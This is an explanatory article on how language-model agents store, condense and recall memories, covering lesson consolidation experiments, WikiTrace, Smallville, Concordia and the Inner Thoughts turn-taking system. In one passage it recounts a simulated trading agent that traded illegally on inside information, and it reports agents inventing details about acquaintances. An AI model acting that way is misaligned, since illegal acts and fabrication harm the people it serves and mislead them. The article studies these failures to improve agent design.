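Zhang and colleagues identify three causes, the first of which is wrong grouping. A model has to group related experiences before it can draw a lesson from them. When the researchers let the model keep raw examples, it sorted out the six types of puzzle, but only after 71 steps and 568 examples. When it had to write lessons from each batch of eight new examples, it often merged different types into one. In other tests, the lessons were better when the researchers sorted the tasks by type beforehand.

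Lessons can also lose the conditions under which they apply, just as the summary lost the word "everywhere". ALFWorld is a text game of household chores. In some tasks the agent must put an object somewhere, and in others it must clean the object first. If a lesson from one kind of task no longer includes its conditions, it will mislead an agent doing the other kind. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, a memory that accumulated lessons across 15 tasks gained overly general entries about five times as fast as memories that started afresh with each task.

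The third cause is a narrow range of experience. When the researchers repeatedly gave the model puzzles of only one type, its lessons came to fit those puzzles, and it kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

These causes concern what the model writes, but the way it updates its memory matters too. The researchers compared several rules for updating after every puzzle, with these results for GPT-5.4 on 50 new puzzles after 400 updates:

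| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the correct solutions | 76.6% |

Banning the model from rewriting lessons, while still letting it delete them, raised accuracy from 43.2% to 64.0%. Hiding the earlier lessons, so that they couldn't influence the new ones, raised it from 50.0% to 70.0%. These two gains are practically the same size, although Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging step. Hiding earlier lessons isn't a practical remedy, because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see, and hiding them no longer helped when the model updated its lessons after every eight puzzles.

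Smallville most resembles the second row. Its software adds reflections without rewriting the old ones, and the model can draw new reflections partly from earlier ones. An early mistake about Klaus could therefore shape later conclusions, but the observations that contradict it would stay in his memory stream. As Park and colleagues designed it, the stream couldn't collapse to a single lesson about frames.

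### Keeping raw memories and choosing what to condense

The simplest remedy is to keep the raw memories. The last row of the table shows the results of doing this on the puzzles, where GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% without memory. In ALFWorld, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with logs of past tasks in its prompt. Three published methods that turned such logs into lessons reached between 58% and 79%.

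Lessons sometimes did better than logs. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks through simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with lessons from one method and at most 70% with logs. In these two comparisons, a model had already condensed each log separately, so the results are stronger evidence against merging and revising lessons than against summarizing each experience once.

But raw logs grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need to condense them. They propose letting the agent decide when to do so, but their repeated runs gave mixed results. With an update after every puzzle, a model that could choose whether to consolidate scored 49.0%, compared with 43.2% for one that had to. With an update after every eight puzzles, the model that could choose did worse, scoring 39.8% compared with 47.8%. Waiting seems more promising, since a model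 that had to consolidate after every 32 puzzles scored 59.0%, perhaps because it could see more clearly which puzzles belonged together.

A system can also test a lesson before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that lessons often helped on tasks like the one they came from but did harm on neighbouring tasks, especially when the wording was broad. Its system tries each new lesson on similar tasks, on tasks near the edge of where the lesson should apply, and on older tasks, and keeps it only if the results support it. Many of the harmful lessons became usable once the system narrowed their scope.

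Repeated consolidation can also correct a mistake. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld that ran out of moves while looking for an apple and a potato. After the agent found both kinds of object in later tasks, consolidation revised its memory to attribute the early failures to the number of moves that searching takes. This is a single case from one run, so it doesn't show how often revision helps.

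Such corrections depend on knowing how much evidence supports a lesson, and software can easily lose that information. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that an early version of one system merged similar lessons and silently dropped the count of experiences supporting each, which a later step needed to choose between lessons. The developers now compare the total before and after every merge, and if the model leaves out a lesson, the software copies it over unchanged.

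An agent that keeps no record of the evidence for a reflection may never discover that the reflection is false. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain software command always fails will stop using it, and so will never see it succeed. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives this example and discusses requiring every reflection to cite specific episodes as a remedy. Smallville's agents already did this in 2023. But citations help only if they are checked, and *Honest Lying* (2026) found that agents acted on false accounts of a task even when evidence from the task contradicted those accounts.

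### Lessons that link to their evidence

WikiTrace, a memory system for agents that do tasks, lets the agent open the evidence behind a lesson before following it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. Another model compared each failure with a successful run and attributed 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases, valid but not applicable to the task in 41, and misused by the agent in 45. In the other 28, the memory contained a better item.

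In one of these failures, an agent in ALFWorld was given the lesson that a task was complete once an object was beside a lit lamp. The log from which the lesson was drawn contradicted it, but the agent couldn't see the log, and it failed a task that it could solve without memory.

WikiTrace links each lesson to the full log of the original attempt and to a short explanation of why that attempt succeeded or failed. It never merges or revises lessons. The agent starts each new task with every lesson in its prompt. It is instructed to open the linked records whenever an action fails, or when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt.

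Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the unrevised lessons alone, and 90.2 with WikiTrace. The lessons added 7.5 points, and the links and the instructions to use them added another 3.2. Three earlier methods, which condense the same experience in other ways, averaged between 80.3 and 81.7.

Lee and colleagues also measured regression, the rate at which an agent fails tasks that it usually solves without memory. For task $i$, let $B_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeded in most of its three runs without memory, and let $M_{i,t}$ be 1 if it succeeded with memory in trial $t$. Then

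$$\mathrm{Regression} = \Pr(M_{i,t} = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

The agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved when it was rerun without memory. This regression rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. Many failures that seem to be caused by memory are therefore ordinary variation between runs, and a good memory can make an agent more dependable than one without memory.

On the three sets of text games, WikiTrace beat the lessons alone even in runs where the agent opened no linked record, so reading the evidence doesn't explain the whole benefit of the links. In those runs the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so the instructions may have made it more selective. It changed its plan in 43% of the runs where it did open a record. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than the lessons alone, and its prompt will become too long if the number of lessons keeps growing.

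A Smallville agent could use the same method with little change, because its reflections already contain pointers to the statements they were based on. Whenever the software retrieved the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated to his research, it could add statements 1, 2, 8 and 15 to the prompt. The model could then check whether those statements support the conclusion, but not whether they are true.

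### A lesson about a task and a reflection about a person

Nearly all this evidence of damage comes from agents that do tasks, and condensing affects task lessons and reflections differently. A task lesson is an instruction to do something under certain conditions. If condensing removes the conditions, the agent does the wrong thing and the task fails. A reflection such as "Klaus is dedicated to his research" is a description that doesn't require any particular action, and it can be slightly too broad and still be a fair guide to what he would say.

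Evidence about real people suggests that a description loses little when it is summarized once. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a model predict their answers to a large social survey. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 60.4% of answers correctly from demographic facts alone and 69.4% from the full interview. From a bullet-point summary of the interview, it predicted 68.7% correctly, keeping 91% of the full interview's advantage over demographic facts.

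People also repeat themselves. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview's questions and answers, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Many different remarks can reveal the same religious or political outlook, so a summary can omit most of them and still convey the outlook. By contrast, the user's request to use type hints everywhere appeared only once.

The same study also tested reflections. In their first analysis, the researchers had an older model, GPT-4o, write notes on each person in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each survey question, the software added one expert's notes to the prompt. The researchers dropped the notes when they moved to Claude Opus 5.5, because the notes made no difference to its performance. A strong model with the whole interview in its prompt can apparently draw such conclusions as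 it answers. Klaus needed reflections partly because his model was weaker and received only a selection of his memories. An agent whose record is too long for its prompt may still need reflections.

A survey is an easy test for summaries because it asks mostly about general attitudes. If a friend asks Klaus what he promised to bring on Friday, he needs a detail that a summary would probably drop. The researchers also summarized each interview only once, while an agent in a long simulation might revise its view of itself every day.

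*CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, revises its agents' reflections, using some of the safeguards that help task agents. At the end of each simulated day, a model writes up to four reflections for each agent. Each must state a tendency, the context in which it applies, the evidence for it and what it implies for future behaviour. The software doesn't store a reflection with little evidence as a separate entry. If a new reflection agrees with an existing one, the model refines the context and adds the new evidence.

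This is still a form of rewriting, and its errors would be harder to notice than those in a puzzle. For example, a revision might turn Klaus's dedication to research into a dedication to hard work in general. He might then choose to spend his hour with a hard-working shopkeeper instead of Maria. The choice would seem reasonable, and no failed task would show that his memory had changed.

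## How recalled memories and plans become the next utterance

When the agent John Lin sees his son Eddy out for a walk, the language model runs several times before John says anything. Some runs condense his memories, another determines whether he should react, and only the last produces his words. Most runs use text produced by earlier ones. The evidence on this process comes from agents that simulate people rather than agents that do tasks, and much of it consists of single cases.

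### From a walk in the garden to a question about music

At 4:56 pm on 13 February, the game server sends John's agent the observation that Eddy is taking a short walk. Most observations need no response (a painter who notices her easel can keep painting), so the software first checks whether this one does.

The system searches John's memory stream twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. The language model then condenses the results into a three-sentence summary.

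The model uses this summary to generate the suggestion that John could ask Eddy about his composition, which sets the topic before either of them speaks. The software then updates John's plan and prompts the model for his opening line, and the model writes, "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?"

Park and colleagues give the layout of that last prompt, which has seven parts:

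| Part of the prompt | Content in John's case | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Character description | His traits, his work and how he feels about his progress in life | Name, age and traits, plus three summaries by the model |
| Date and time | 13 February, 4:56 pm | The game clock |
| Status | He is back home early from work | The model's description of his current action |
| Observation | He saw Eddy taking a short walk | The game server, using the model's description of Eddy's action |
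| Memory summary | Eddy is his son, is writing a composition and likes to walk around the garden | The model, from the memories it received |
| Intention | He is asking Eddy about the composition | The model's decision about how to react |
| Question | What would he say to Eddy? | A fixed template |

Every part of the prompt except the time and the closing question contains text that the model wrote. A summary replaces the original wording of John's retrieved memories.

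The software builds the character description from three more searches, for John's core characteristics, his current occupation and his feelings about his recent progress in life. The model summarizes the results of each search. Many other prompts use the same description, so the software keeps a copy and refreshes it at regular intervals.

Before Eddy replies, the software searches his stream for memories about his relationship with John and memories related to what John just said. The summary of these memories describes John as a caring father who takes an interest in Eddy's schoolwork and knows about the composition. If the model decides that Eddy will respond, the software adds the dialogue so far, word for word, to the summary and prompts the model for his reply. Eddy replies that it's going well and that he has been taking walks around the garden to clear his head and get some inspiration.

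Feng and colleagues suggest summarizing the dialogue when it gets long. That would shorten the prompt but remove the only part of it that records the other person's exact words.

### Plans as stored intentions

Eddy's walk came from a plan. Each entry in a plan gives a place, a starting time and a duration. In one of Klaus Mueller's entries, he reads and takes notes for his research paper at the desk in his dorm room for 180 minutes, starting at 9 a.m.

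To plan Eddy's day, the software gives the model his character description, a summary of his previous day, and a numbered list that stops at "1)". The model then completes the list. In the description, Eddy wants to spend more hours on his composition, and the completed plan has him working on it from one to five in the afternoon.

The model divides this block into hours and then minutes, so Eddy has a light snack at 4:00 and takes a short walk around his workspace at 4:05. Without these smaller steps, an artist who planned to paint for four hours would paint the whole time without mixing paint, taking a break or cleaning up. The software adds the small steps only for the near future because later parts of the plan are likely to change.

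A phrase in Eddy's description can therefore lead to an afternoon of composing, a break, a walk, an observation in John's memory stream and finally John's question. (The published plan has Eddy cleaning up his workspace from 4:50, so either he had changed his plan by 4:56 or the paper's examples come from different runs.)

Klaus ate lunch three times because none of the prompts included anything about the rest of his day. A plan schedules lunch once, so at one o'clock the agent already has something else to do.

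A memory of having just eaten might also have prevented the second lunch, but only if the search had found it at the right moment. Park and colleagues' example doesn't show whether the agent ate twice because it lacked a plan or because it lacked recent memories, since the prompts without a plan contained no recent memories either.

An agent also uses its plans to answer questions about the future. When the researchers asked Klaus what he would have just finished doing at one o'clock, he said he would have just eaten lunch at Hobbs Cafe.

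After each reaction, the model rewrites the rest of the agent's plan. Park and colleagues suggest that the software could save computation by replacing only the parts that no longer fit. This might also make agents more reliable, because the model can leave out an evening appointment when it rewrites everything.

An agent can also talk about an intention that never becomes a plan. Of the twelve agents invited to Isabella's Valentine's Day party, only five came. Three of the other seven explained that they had other commitments. The remaining four expressed interest in the party in interviews but had not planned to go.

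### Concordia's equations

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes the step from memory to speech more formally. It introduced Concordia, Google DeepMind's software library for building simulations with generative agents. In Concordia, an agent describes what it wants to do, and a Game Master, which also runs on a language model, determines what happens. The Game Master is named after the storyteller in games like *Dungeons & Dragons*.

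A Concordia agent has a long-term memory and a set of components. Each component holds a short text about one aspect of the agent, such as its identity, its plan or its present situation. The agent acts and updates its components by drawing text from the model:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t)), \qquad z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t))$$

The symbols have these meanings:

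- $p$ is the language model. The dot stands for any continuation of the prompt, and $\sim$ means that the software draws one at random according to the model's probabilities.
- $a_t$ is what the agent does or says at step $t$.
- $\mathbf{m}_t$ is everything in long-term memory, including the latest observations. (Luo and colleagues write the whole store as $M$ and use $m_t$ for the few memories that the software selects.)
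- $z^i_t$ is the current text of component $i$, for example "Alice is at work", and $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the set of all these texts.
- $f^a$ turns the components into the prompt for the action. In the simplest case, it joins their texts together in a fixed order.
- $f^i$ builds the prompt that updates component $i$. It can search the memory and can also include the text of other components.

John's afternoon fits this form. His character description, status, memory summary and intention all act as components, and his opening line is $a_t$.

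The memory $\mathbf{m}_t$ appears in the equation for updating components but not in the equation for acting. Speech can therefore depend on memory only through the components. If two agents with quite different pasts had the same text in every component, the model would assign the same probabilities to everything they might say. Information theory states the limit precisely:

$$I(\mathbf{m}; a) \le I(\mathbf{m}; \mathbf{z})$$

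Here $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. An utterance can't reveal more about an agent's memory than the components used to produce it. If a detail is missing from those components, the model may guess it correctly in the last call but can't recover it.

How much this matters depends on the design. If a component includes recent observations and retrieved memories in their original wording, little is lost before the final call. Components can also use ordinary code, such as a hunger component that tracks how many calories an agent has eaten and how long ago. This could have shown that Klaus had already had lunch.

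Designers also choose how often each component updates. Updating the agent's identity description less often saves computation and keeps the agent consistent, but the description may become outdated.

### Three questions before acting

Many Concordia agents have components based on an idea by the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who proposed that people generally act as though they answer three questions: What sort of situation am I in? What sort of person am I? How would someone like me behave in this situation?

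The model answers each question from the agent's memories, and the answers become part of the prompt for the agent's action. In one of the library's original examples, four friends are stuck in a snowed-in pub, and two of them are arguing about a crashed car. The three questions are these agents' only components.

Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, used the same questions when they recreated a 1975 psychology experiment. An experimenter assigns a volunteer to eat a dead earthworm and leaves the room. Ten minutes later, the experimenter returns, apologises for a mistake and offers the volunteer the choice of measuring the worm instead. In the original experiment, 80% of volunteers still chose to eat it.

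Simulated volunteers that answered the three questions ate the worm in 86% of 50 runs. Volunteers using the same model without these reasoning steps never ate it. When the experimenter offered a choice from the beginning, only 8% of the agents that answered the questions ate the worm, so the questions don't simply make agents more willing to eat worms. After waiting ten minutes to eat one, an agent might describe itself as someone who sees things through, and that description would be in the prompt when it has to choose.

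The researchers adjusted the scenes and prompts until their agents reproduced the known results, so the match with the human figure is weak evidence that people reason this way. But the gap between 86% and 0% shows that text written between recalling memories and acting can change what an agent does.

### Later versions of Concordia

In October 2024, a component that many Concordia agents used for finding similar memories stopped giving weight to recency and importance and relied on similarity alone. *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia*, a copy of the developers' release notes on Ecosyste.ms, records the change and the developers' warning that agents might behave differently as a result. Two studies that both used Concordia agents could therefore differ in which memories those agents recalled.

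Version 2 followed in July 2025. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) explain that each agent now has any number of context components, which contribute text, and exactly one acting component, which turns that text into an action. A researcher can replace only the acting component to test whether a strange remark came from the agent's context or from how the agent used that context. The Game Master, which already had components in 2023, is now the same kind of software object as the agents.

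The new version also lets designers choose how agents take turns. In a conversation like John and Eddy's, each speaker needs the other's last line before answering, so the software runs the agents one after another. It can also run them all at once, which suits a market where everyone submits bids at the same time, or let them act at any time, as on social media.

People who don't write code can also use the library through a web interface, which the United Nations University released as open source (*The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source*, 2026).

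### Where a detail can disappear

When John told his wife, Mei, about Eddy's composition, he said that Eddy was having fun with it. He didn't mention that it was due that week, although Eddy had told him that too.

The deadline could have been lost at any of four stages, and John's words would be the same in each case. The search may have missed it, or the model may have left it out when summarizing the search results. The model's output at the planning step may have had John share some cheerful news, which made the deadline irrelevant. Or the deadline may have been in the final prompt but left out of John's sentence.

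Losses compound across the stages. If each of the four stages independently kept a given detail 80% of the time, the detail would reach the listener only about 41% of the time. Many of these omissions are harmless. People leave things out too, and an agent that recited everything it had retrieved would be tiresome and not very believable.

Because each step produces readable text, a researcher can check the intermediate results to find which step lost the deadline. Vezhnevets and colleagues made this argument in their 2023 paper, with the example of a simulated financial trader that traded illegally on inside information. The records might show that the agent failed to retrieve its instruction not to break the law. A designer could then repair that step or have the model criticise several plans before choosing one. The records don't show why the model wrote what it did within a single call.

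Each of the four stages can also add something to what the agent says. A search can return an irrelevant memory, a summary can connect two facts wrongly, a decision can give the agent a purpose that none of its memories support, and wording can add a manner of speaking. For example, Mei often greeted her husband John formally, asked politely about his day and ended with "It was good talking to you as always." Park and colleagues suspect that this formality came from instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. It also seems to have made the agents more polite.

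### How early text sets the tone

In the agents that Matyas and colleagues built, the model starts each two-minute step by condensing all the agent's memories into a few sentences about its current situation. This summary goes into every later part of the agent's reasoning, so an error in it can affect all of that reasoning, not just one conversation as an error in John's opening line does.

In two of their agent designs, the summary also affects which memories the software looks up. The model picks three topics from the summary, and the software retrieves three memories for each. If the summary omits something that is bothering the agent, the model probably won't choose it as a topic, so the software probably won't search for memories about it. In Smallville, by contrast, the search comes before the summary.

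The opening scene can have a similar effect. In early versions of the worm experiment, every agent started in a library, which the researchers had meant to be neutral. The library and the agents' interest in taking part in a study led them to act like academic researchers, and they became preoccupied with the ethics of the procedure instead of the prospect of eating a worm. The researchers solved this by having each agent generate a starting place that suited its character, such as its home or workplace.

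A single word in a summary can alter the facts. In *Designing Reliable Experiments with Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, García Navarro, Koneva and colleagues (2024) used Concordia to simulate an invented social network called ConnectNet. They wrote nine statements about the network, including that it had no official fact-checkers, so misinformation could spread quickly. A model then summarized the statements to give all the agents a shared background. The summary reads, "Despite the lack of official fact-checkers, misinformation can spread easily," where "despite" wrongly implies that the lack of fact-checkers would hinder misinformation.

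In the original, misinformation spreads because there are no fact-checkers, but the summary's "despite" implies that their absence should have prevented the spread. The summary also left out that users could follow one another. Both points matter in this simulation because one of its five characters, Charlie, is there to spread misinformation.

In Smallville, the character description probably influences more of an agent's behavior than any other text of this kind, because the software uses it in prompts for plans, reactions and speech. If the model once described Eddy as worried about his progress, he could sound worried in every conversation until the software refreshed the description. A worried remark would look consistent with his character, even if his memories gave him little reason to worry.

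### Filling gaps with general knowledge

Isabella had heard that Sam Moore was running in the local election, and she confirmed it when the researchers asked. She then added that "he's going to make an announcement tomorrow". She and Sam had never discussed an announcement, but it was a reasonable guess because candidates often make them.

Yuriko, another resident, described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. The model had learned about the eighteenth-century economist of the same name from its training text. Yuriko's remark is absurd to anyone who recognises the book, while Isabella's would pass unnoticed in most conversations. In both cases, the prompt required a plausible answer but contained only a few facts, and the model probably filled in the rest from what it had learned about the world.

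Eddy's reply to his father may be a milder case. He mentions walking around the garden, but the parts of his prompt that Park and colleagues print mention only a short walk around his workplace. The garden may have come from his character description, which they don't print in full, or the model may have added it. The detail was correct either way, because the software had sent him to the garden, so a listener couldn't tell whether it was recalled or made up.

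Complete inventions seem to have been rare in Smallville. The researchers checked 453 answers about whether agents knew of one another and found six (1.3%) in which an agent falsely claimed to know of another. The check didn't cover invented details about real acquaintances, so embellishments like Isabella's could be much more common.

The model's general knowledge can also affect what agents do. The college dormitory in Smallville had a bathroom for one person, but some agents walked in while someone else was using it, because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. Park and colleagues suggest calling it a "one-person bathroom", which would put the missing fact into the prompt.

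Matyas and colleagues had to do this repeatedly. One experiment depended on agents finding it boring to turn pegs on a board, but many agents treated the task as a meditative exercise or a test of concentration. The researchers changed the experimenter's instructions, narrowed the question about what the agent would do next, and added a memory in which the agent found the task tedious. They found that they needed all three changes.

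This makes the agents' behaviour more predictable, but it also means that the researchers themselves wrote the boredom into the agents' memories. It also works only for gaps that someone has noticed. A memory of her neighbour's real job might have kept *Wealth of Nations* out of Yuriko's answer, but a designer would first have to realise that his name could cause trouble.

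## How an agent decides whether to voice a private thought

When John Lin asked his son about his composition, the son was clearly the one who should answer. In a group, anyone could often reply to a remark, so an agent needs a way to decide whether to speak. One approach is to have the language model write private thoughts throughout the conversation and voice one only when there is enough reason to. Liu, Wu and colleagues built such a system for text chats, called Inner Thoughts (*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, 2025). The evidence on this approach comes from conversational agents.

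### Why predicting the next speaker isn't enough

Earlier systems mostly predicted who would speak next and generated a message for the agent if it was the predicted speaker. Liu and colleagues tested such predictions on logs of online group chats, giving each model the participants' names and the last five messages. GPT-4o correctly predicted the next speaker 69.7% of the time when someone had been addressed. When a message was open to everyone, as about 95% were, it was right only 12.1% of the time, slightly below the 12.7% expected from random guessing.

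GPT-3.5 did much better on a different question, after the researchers trained it further on the chats and let it answer "anyone" when the next turn was open to all. It was right 85% of the time for open messages and 77% of the time for messages addressed to someone. A model can apparently detect that anyone could speak next even when it can't predict who will.

Liu and colleagues conclude that taking an open turn depends on each person's private thoughts, which the transcript doesn't show. Newer models still predict such decisions poorly. In *Speak or Stay Silent*, Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether a given participant would speak next, where guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result, 64.5% on financial calls. On scenes from the sitcom *Friends*, it scored 60.5%, but three human judges averaged only 63.8%, so the task itself accounts for much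 of the difficulty.

Models can also pick one person as the next speaker even when several could reasonably speak. In *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Mori, Inoue and colleagues (2026) found this tendency and showed that stating the rules of turn-taking in the prompt reduces it.

### From a trigger to a thought

Inner Thoughts has five stages: trigger, retrieval, thought formation, evaluation and participation. A new message or ten seconds of silence triggers the process. After one such silence, an agent formed the thought that nobody had spoken for ten seconds and that perhaps it should suggest a new topic.

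The software then searches the agent's memories. For a memory $x$ and the latest message $u$, it computes

$$\mathrm{saliency}(x,u) = \max\big(\mathrm{sim}(x,u),\ \mathrm{sim}(x,u')\big)\cdot w_x \cdot 0.95^{\,n}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, $w_x$ is a weight the user can set, and $n$ is the number of steps since the software last accessed the memory. The model writes $u'$, a one-sentence interpretation of what the speaker meant, because a short message may share little with a relevant memory. The agent recalls every memory whose saliency is above 0.3.

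Suppose a memory has a similarity of 0.5 and a weight of 1. Nine steps after its last access, its saliency is $0.5 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.315$, so the agent recalls it. After twelve steps, the saliency is 0.27, which is too low for the agent to recall it.

Smallville's software adds each memory's scores, so a recent memory can rank highly even if it is off topic. Multiplying the scores prevents this, since a similarity near zero keeps the product near zero. Because the threshold is fixed, a search can also return nothing if no memory reaches it.

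But multiplication makes forgetting harsher. Similarity can't exceed 1, and $0.95^{24}$ is about 0.29, so a memory with a weight of 1 that goes 24 steps without access can score at most about 0.29, which is too low for it ever to be recalled again, even if someone repeats it word for word. The simulated chats in the study lasted 15 turns, probably too short for this to matter. A character in a long simulation would need slower decay or larger weights.

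The model next writes quick and deliberate thoughts, each fewer than 15 words long. Quick thoughts react to the last few messages, for example by acknowledging them or showing interest. Deliberate thoughts also draw on the recalled memories, and the model notes which memory or message prompted each one. Liu and colleagues took this division from psychology's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, careful thinking. People in their study described both kinds.

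### Thoughts that stay in the pool

The software adds each new thought to a pool, and at the next trigger it searches both the pool and long-term memory. An unspoken thought can therefore shape a later remark. In one simulated chat, an agent thought about its morning run but didn't mention it because the others were discussing something else. When the conversation turned to the weather and outdoor activities, the agent formed a new thought that it should mention the run.

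Thoughts can also develop in the pool. Another agent recalled writing songs the previous weekend. As the others talked about music, this memory became a thought about whether Daisy wrote songs too, and the agent asked her. When she said yes, the agent next thought of sharing that it had written one.

The paper is unclear about whether an agent can voice an old thought unchanged. In the written description, the agent chooses from the latest batch of thoughts, but in the algorithm it chooses from the whole pool. If the written description is right, an old thought can influence speech only by prompting a new one.

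Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues adapted the system to Werewolf in *Beyond What to Say* (2026). Werewolf is a party game in which villagers try to identify and vote out a secret werewolf. The software finds old thoughts by comparing the latest message with the message that prompted each thought, so a player facing a familiar accusation can return to its earlier reasoning.

In one game, a player called Mei had correctly declared that George was the werewolf, and the others had voted her out. The next day, another player asked George why he considered Mei's verdict false. The software retrieved his earlier idea of making Mei name one decisive statement and then showing that it was weak. George replied that if her verdict rested on a single statement, that was surely a weak basis for a decision. The software also retrieved an outdated thought, his plan to propose voting against Mei, who was already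 out of the game.

### Eight reasons to speak

Liu and colleagues recruited 24 people in groups of three to find out why people voice some thoughts and keep others back. Each group held four ten-minute text chats, in which they planned a trip, chatted casually, debated and brainstormed. The participants then went through each chat message by message, explaining what they had been thinking and why they had or hadn't said it. The researchers identified eight motives from 394 quotations.

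| Motive | Mentions | When people tended to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 77 | The topic matched their knowledge, interests or experience |
| Information gap | 33 | Something was missing or unclear |
| Balance | 33 | They wanted everyone to have a fair share of the conversation |
| Coherence | 30 | The thought followed from what someone had just said |
| Dynamics | 30 | The conversation had paused or was losing momentum |
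| Expected impact | 23 | The thought could open a new topic or steer the discussion |
| Originality | 16 | Nobody had made the point yet |
| Urgency | 14 | An error or misunderstanding needed correcting at once |

The counts show how often people mentioned a motive, which may differ from how strongly it influenced them. All the participants came from one institution and most knew each other fairly well, so a group of strangers might, for instance, care more about balance.

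The software gives the model the eight motives, without weighting them by the counts, and has it write the two strongest reasons for voicing a thought, then the two strongest reasons against. The researchers found informally that asking for both sides made the ratings less inflated. The model then rates the agent's motivation from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 means the agent wouldn't voice the thought even if invited to speak, and 5 means it would interrupt someone to do so.

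### From a rating to a decision

A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating, and the software uses these probabilities to compute an average. It then raises the result by 2% for each turn since the agent last spoke:

$$\mathrm{score} = 1.02^{\,k} \sum_{s=1}^{5} p(s)\, s$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of rating $s$, and $k$ is the number of turns the agent has been silent. If the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the average is $0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2$. Five silent turns raise it to about 4.64.

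Whether the agent speaks depends on whose turn it is. If someone has addressed the agent, it voices its highest-rated thought, however low the score. If the floor is open, it speaks when its best thought reaches a speaking threshold. If no thought reaches that threshold, it may still make a quick remark, with a probability the designer sets. If someone else has been addressed, the agent speaks only when a thought reaches a higher threshold for interrupting.

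Liu and colleagues used these settings to give a chatbot three styles:

| Style | Probability of a quick remark | Speaking threshold | Interrupting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stop chatter | 0.7 | 4.49 | 4.8 |
| Active contributor | 0.2 | 3.59 | 4.8 |
| Selective participant | 0 | 4.09 | 5 |

When any agent may speak next, the active contributor and the selective participant will both voice a thought that scores 4.2. The non-stop chatter has the highest speaking threshold of the three, so it withholds the thought, but it has a 70% chance of making a quick remark instead. Most of its talking comes from these quick remarks, which don't have to meet the threshold.

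The adjustment for silence can produce odd behaviour because it raises a thought's score even when the thought has become no more urgent, and the published formula has no cap. After seven silent turns, the same thought scores 4.82, which is enough for two of the three chatbots to interrupt someone. After nine, it scores 5.02 and passes even the selective participant's threshold.

Twelve people, in pairs, chatted with all three versions. Six preferred the active contributor, four the non-stop chatter and two the selective participant. Seven liked the selective participant least because it seemed passive or uninterested. The active contributor also had a more assertive tone, so the thresholds may not fully explain its popularity.

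*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) objects that Inner Thoughts reduces motivation to a single number. An agent that wants to correct a dangerous error and an agent that wants to fill a silence could both score 4.2, and the participation rules would treat them alike. The model also writes out its reasons, and a designer could use them in those rules, but the published algorithm uses only the score.

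### Wanting to speak and getting the floor

When several agents want to speak at once, a simulation needs a way to choose who goes next. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang et al., 2026) studied this in simulated town-hall meetings about requiring solar panels. At every step, each agent privately rated how much the discussion conflicted with its views and how risky it would be to speak, and indicated whether it wanted to. Each agent kept these private states in its own memory.

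Under a fixed speaking order, an increase of 0.1 in an agent's sense of conflict (on a scale from 0 to 1) multiplied the odds that it wanted to speak by about 4.3. The same increase in pressure to stay silent cut those odds to about a quarter of what they had been. Both effects were weaker when agents could volunteer. Among agents that already wanted to speak, these ratings had little effect on which one spoke, which depended mainly on the rules for taking turns. When agents could volunteer, the software chose the one with the shortest estimated thinking time, regardless of how motivated the others were.

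The type of memory seems to have affected agents' stated wish to speak indirectly. Agents that kept a running summary of the discussion reported more pressure to stay silent than agents that kept the latest rounds, but memory type had no significant direct effect on the wish to speak. Perhaps a summary makes the general mood of a meeting more obvious. The strong link between the ratings and the wish to speak may show only that the model writes consistent answers, because it generated both as parts of the same internal state.

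### How well Inner Thoughts worked

For their main evaluation, Liu and colleagues simulated 100 casual group chats, 50 with Inner Thoughts and 50 with a baseline. Each chat had four agents and lasted 15 turns. The baseline used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model to predict the next speaker, then wrote that agent's line from a fixed description of its character. Ten people each watched five pairs of chats, played back at human typing speed.

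Inner Thoughts scored significantly higher on all seven measures: human-likeness, coherence, engagement, intelligence, appropriateness of turn-taking, initiative and adaptability. The statistical evidence was strongest for turn-taking and coherence. The viewers preferred the Inner Thoughts chat in 41 of the 50 pairs (82%).

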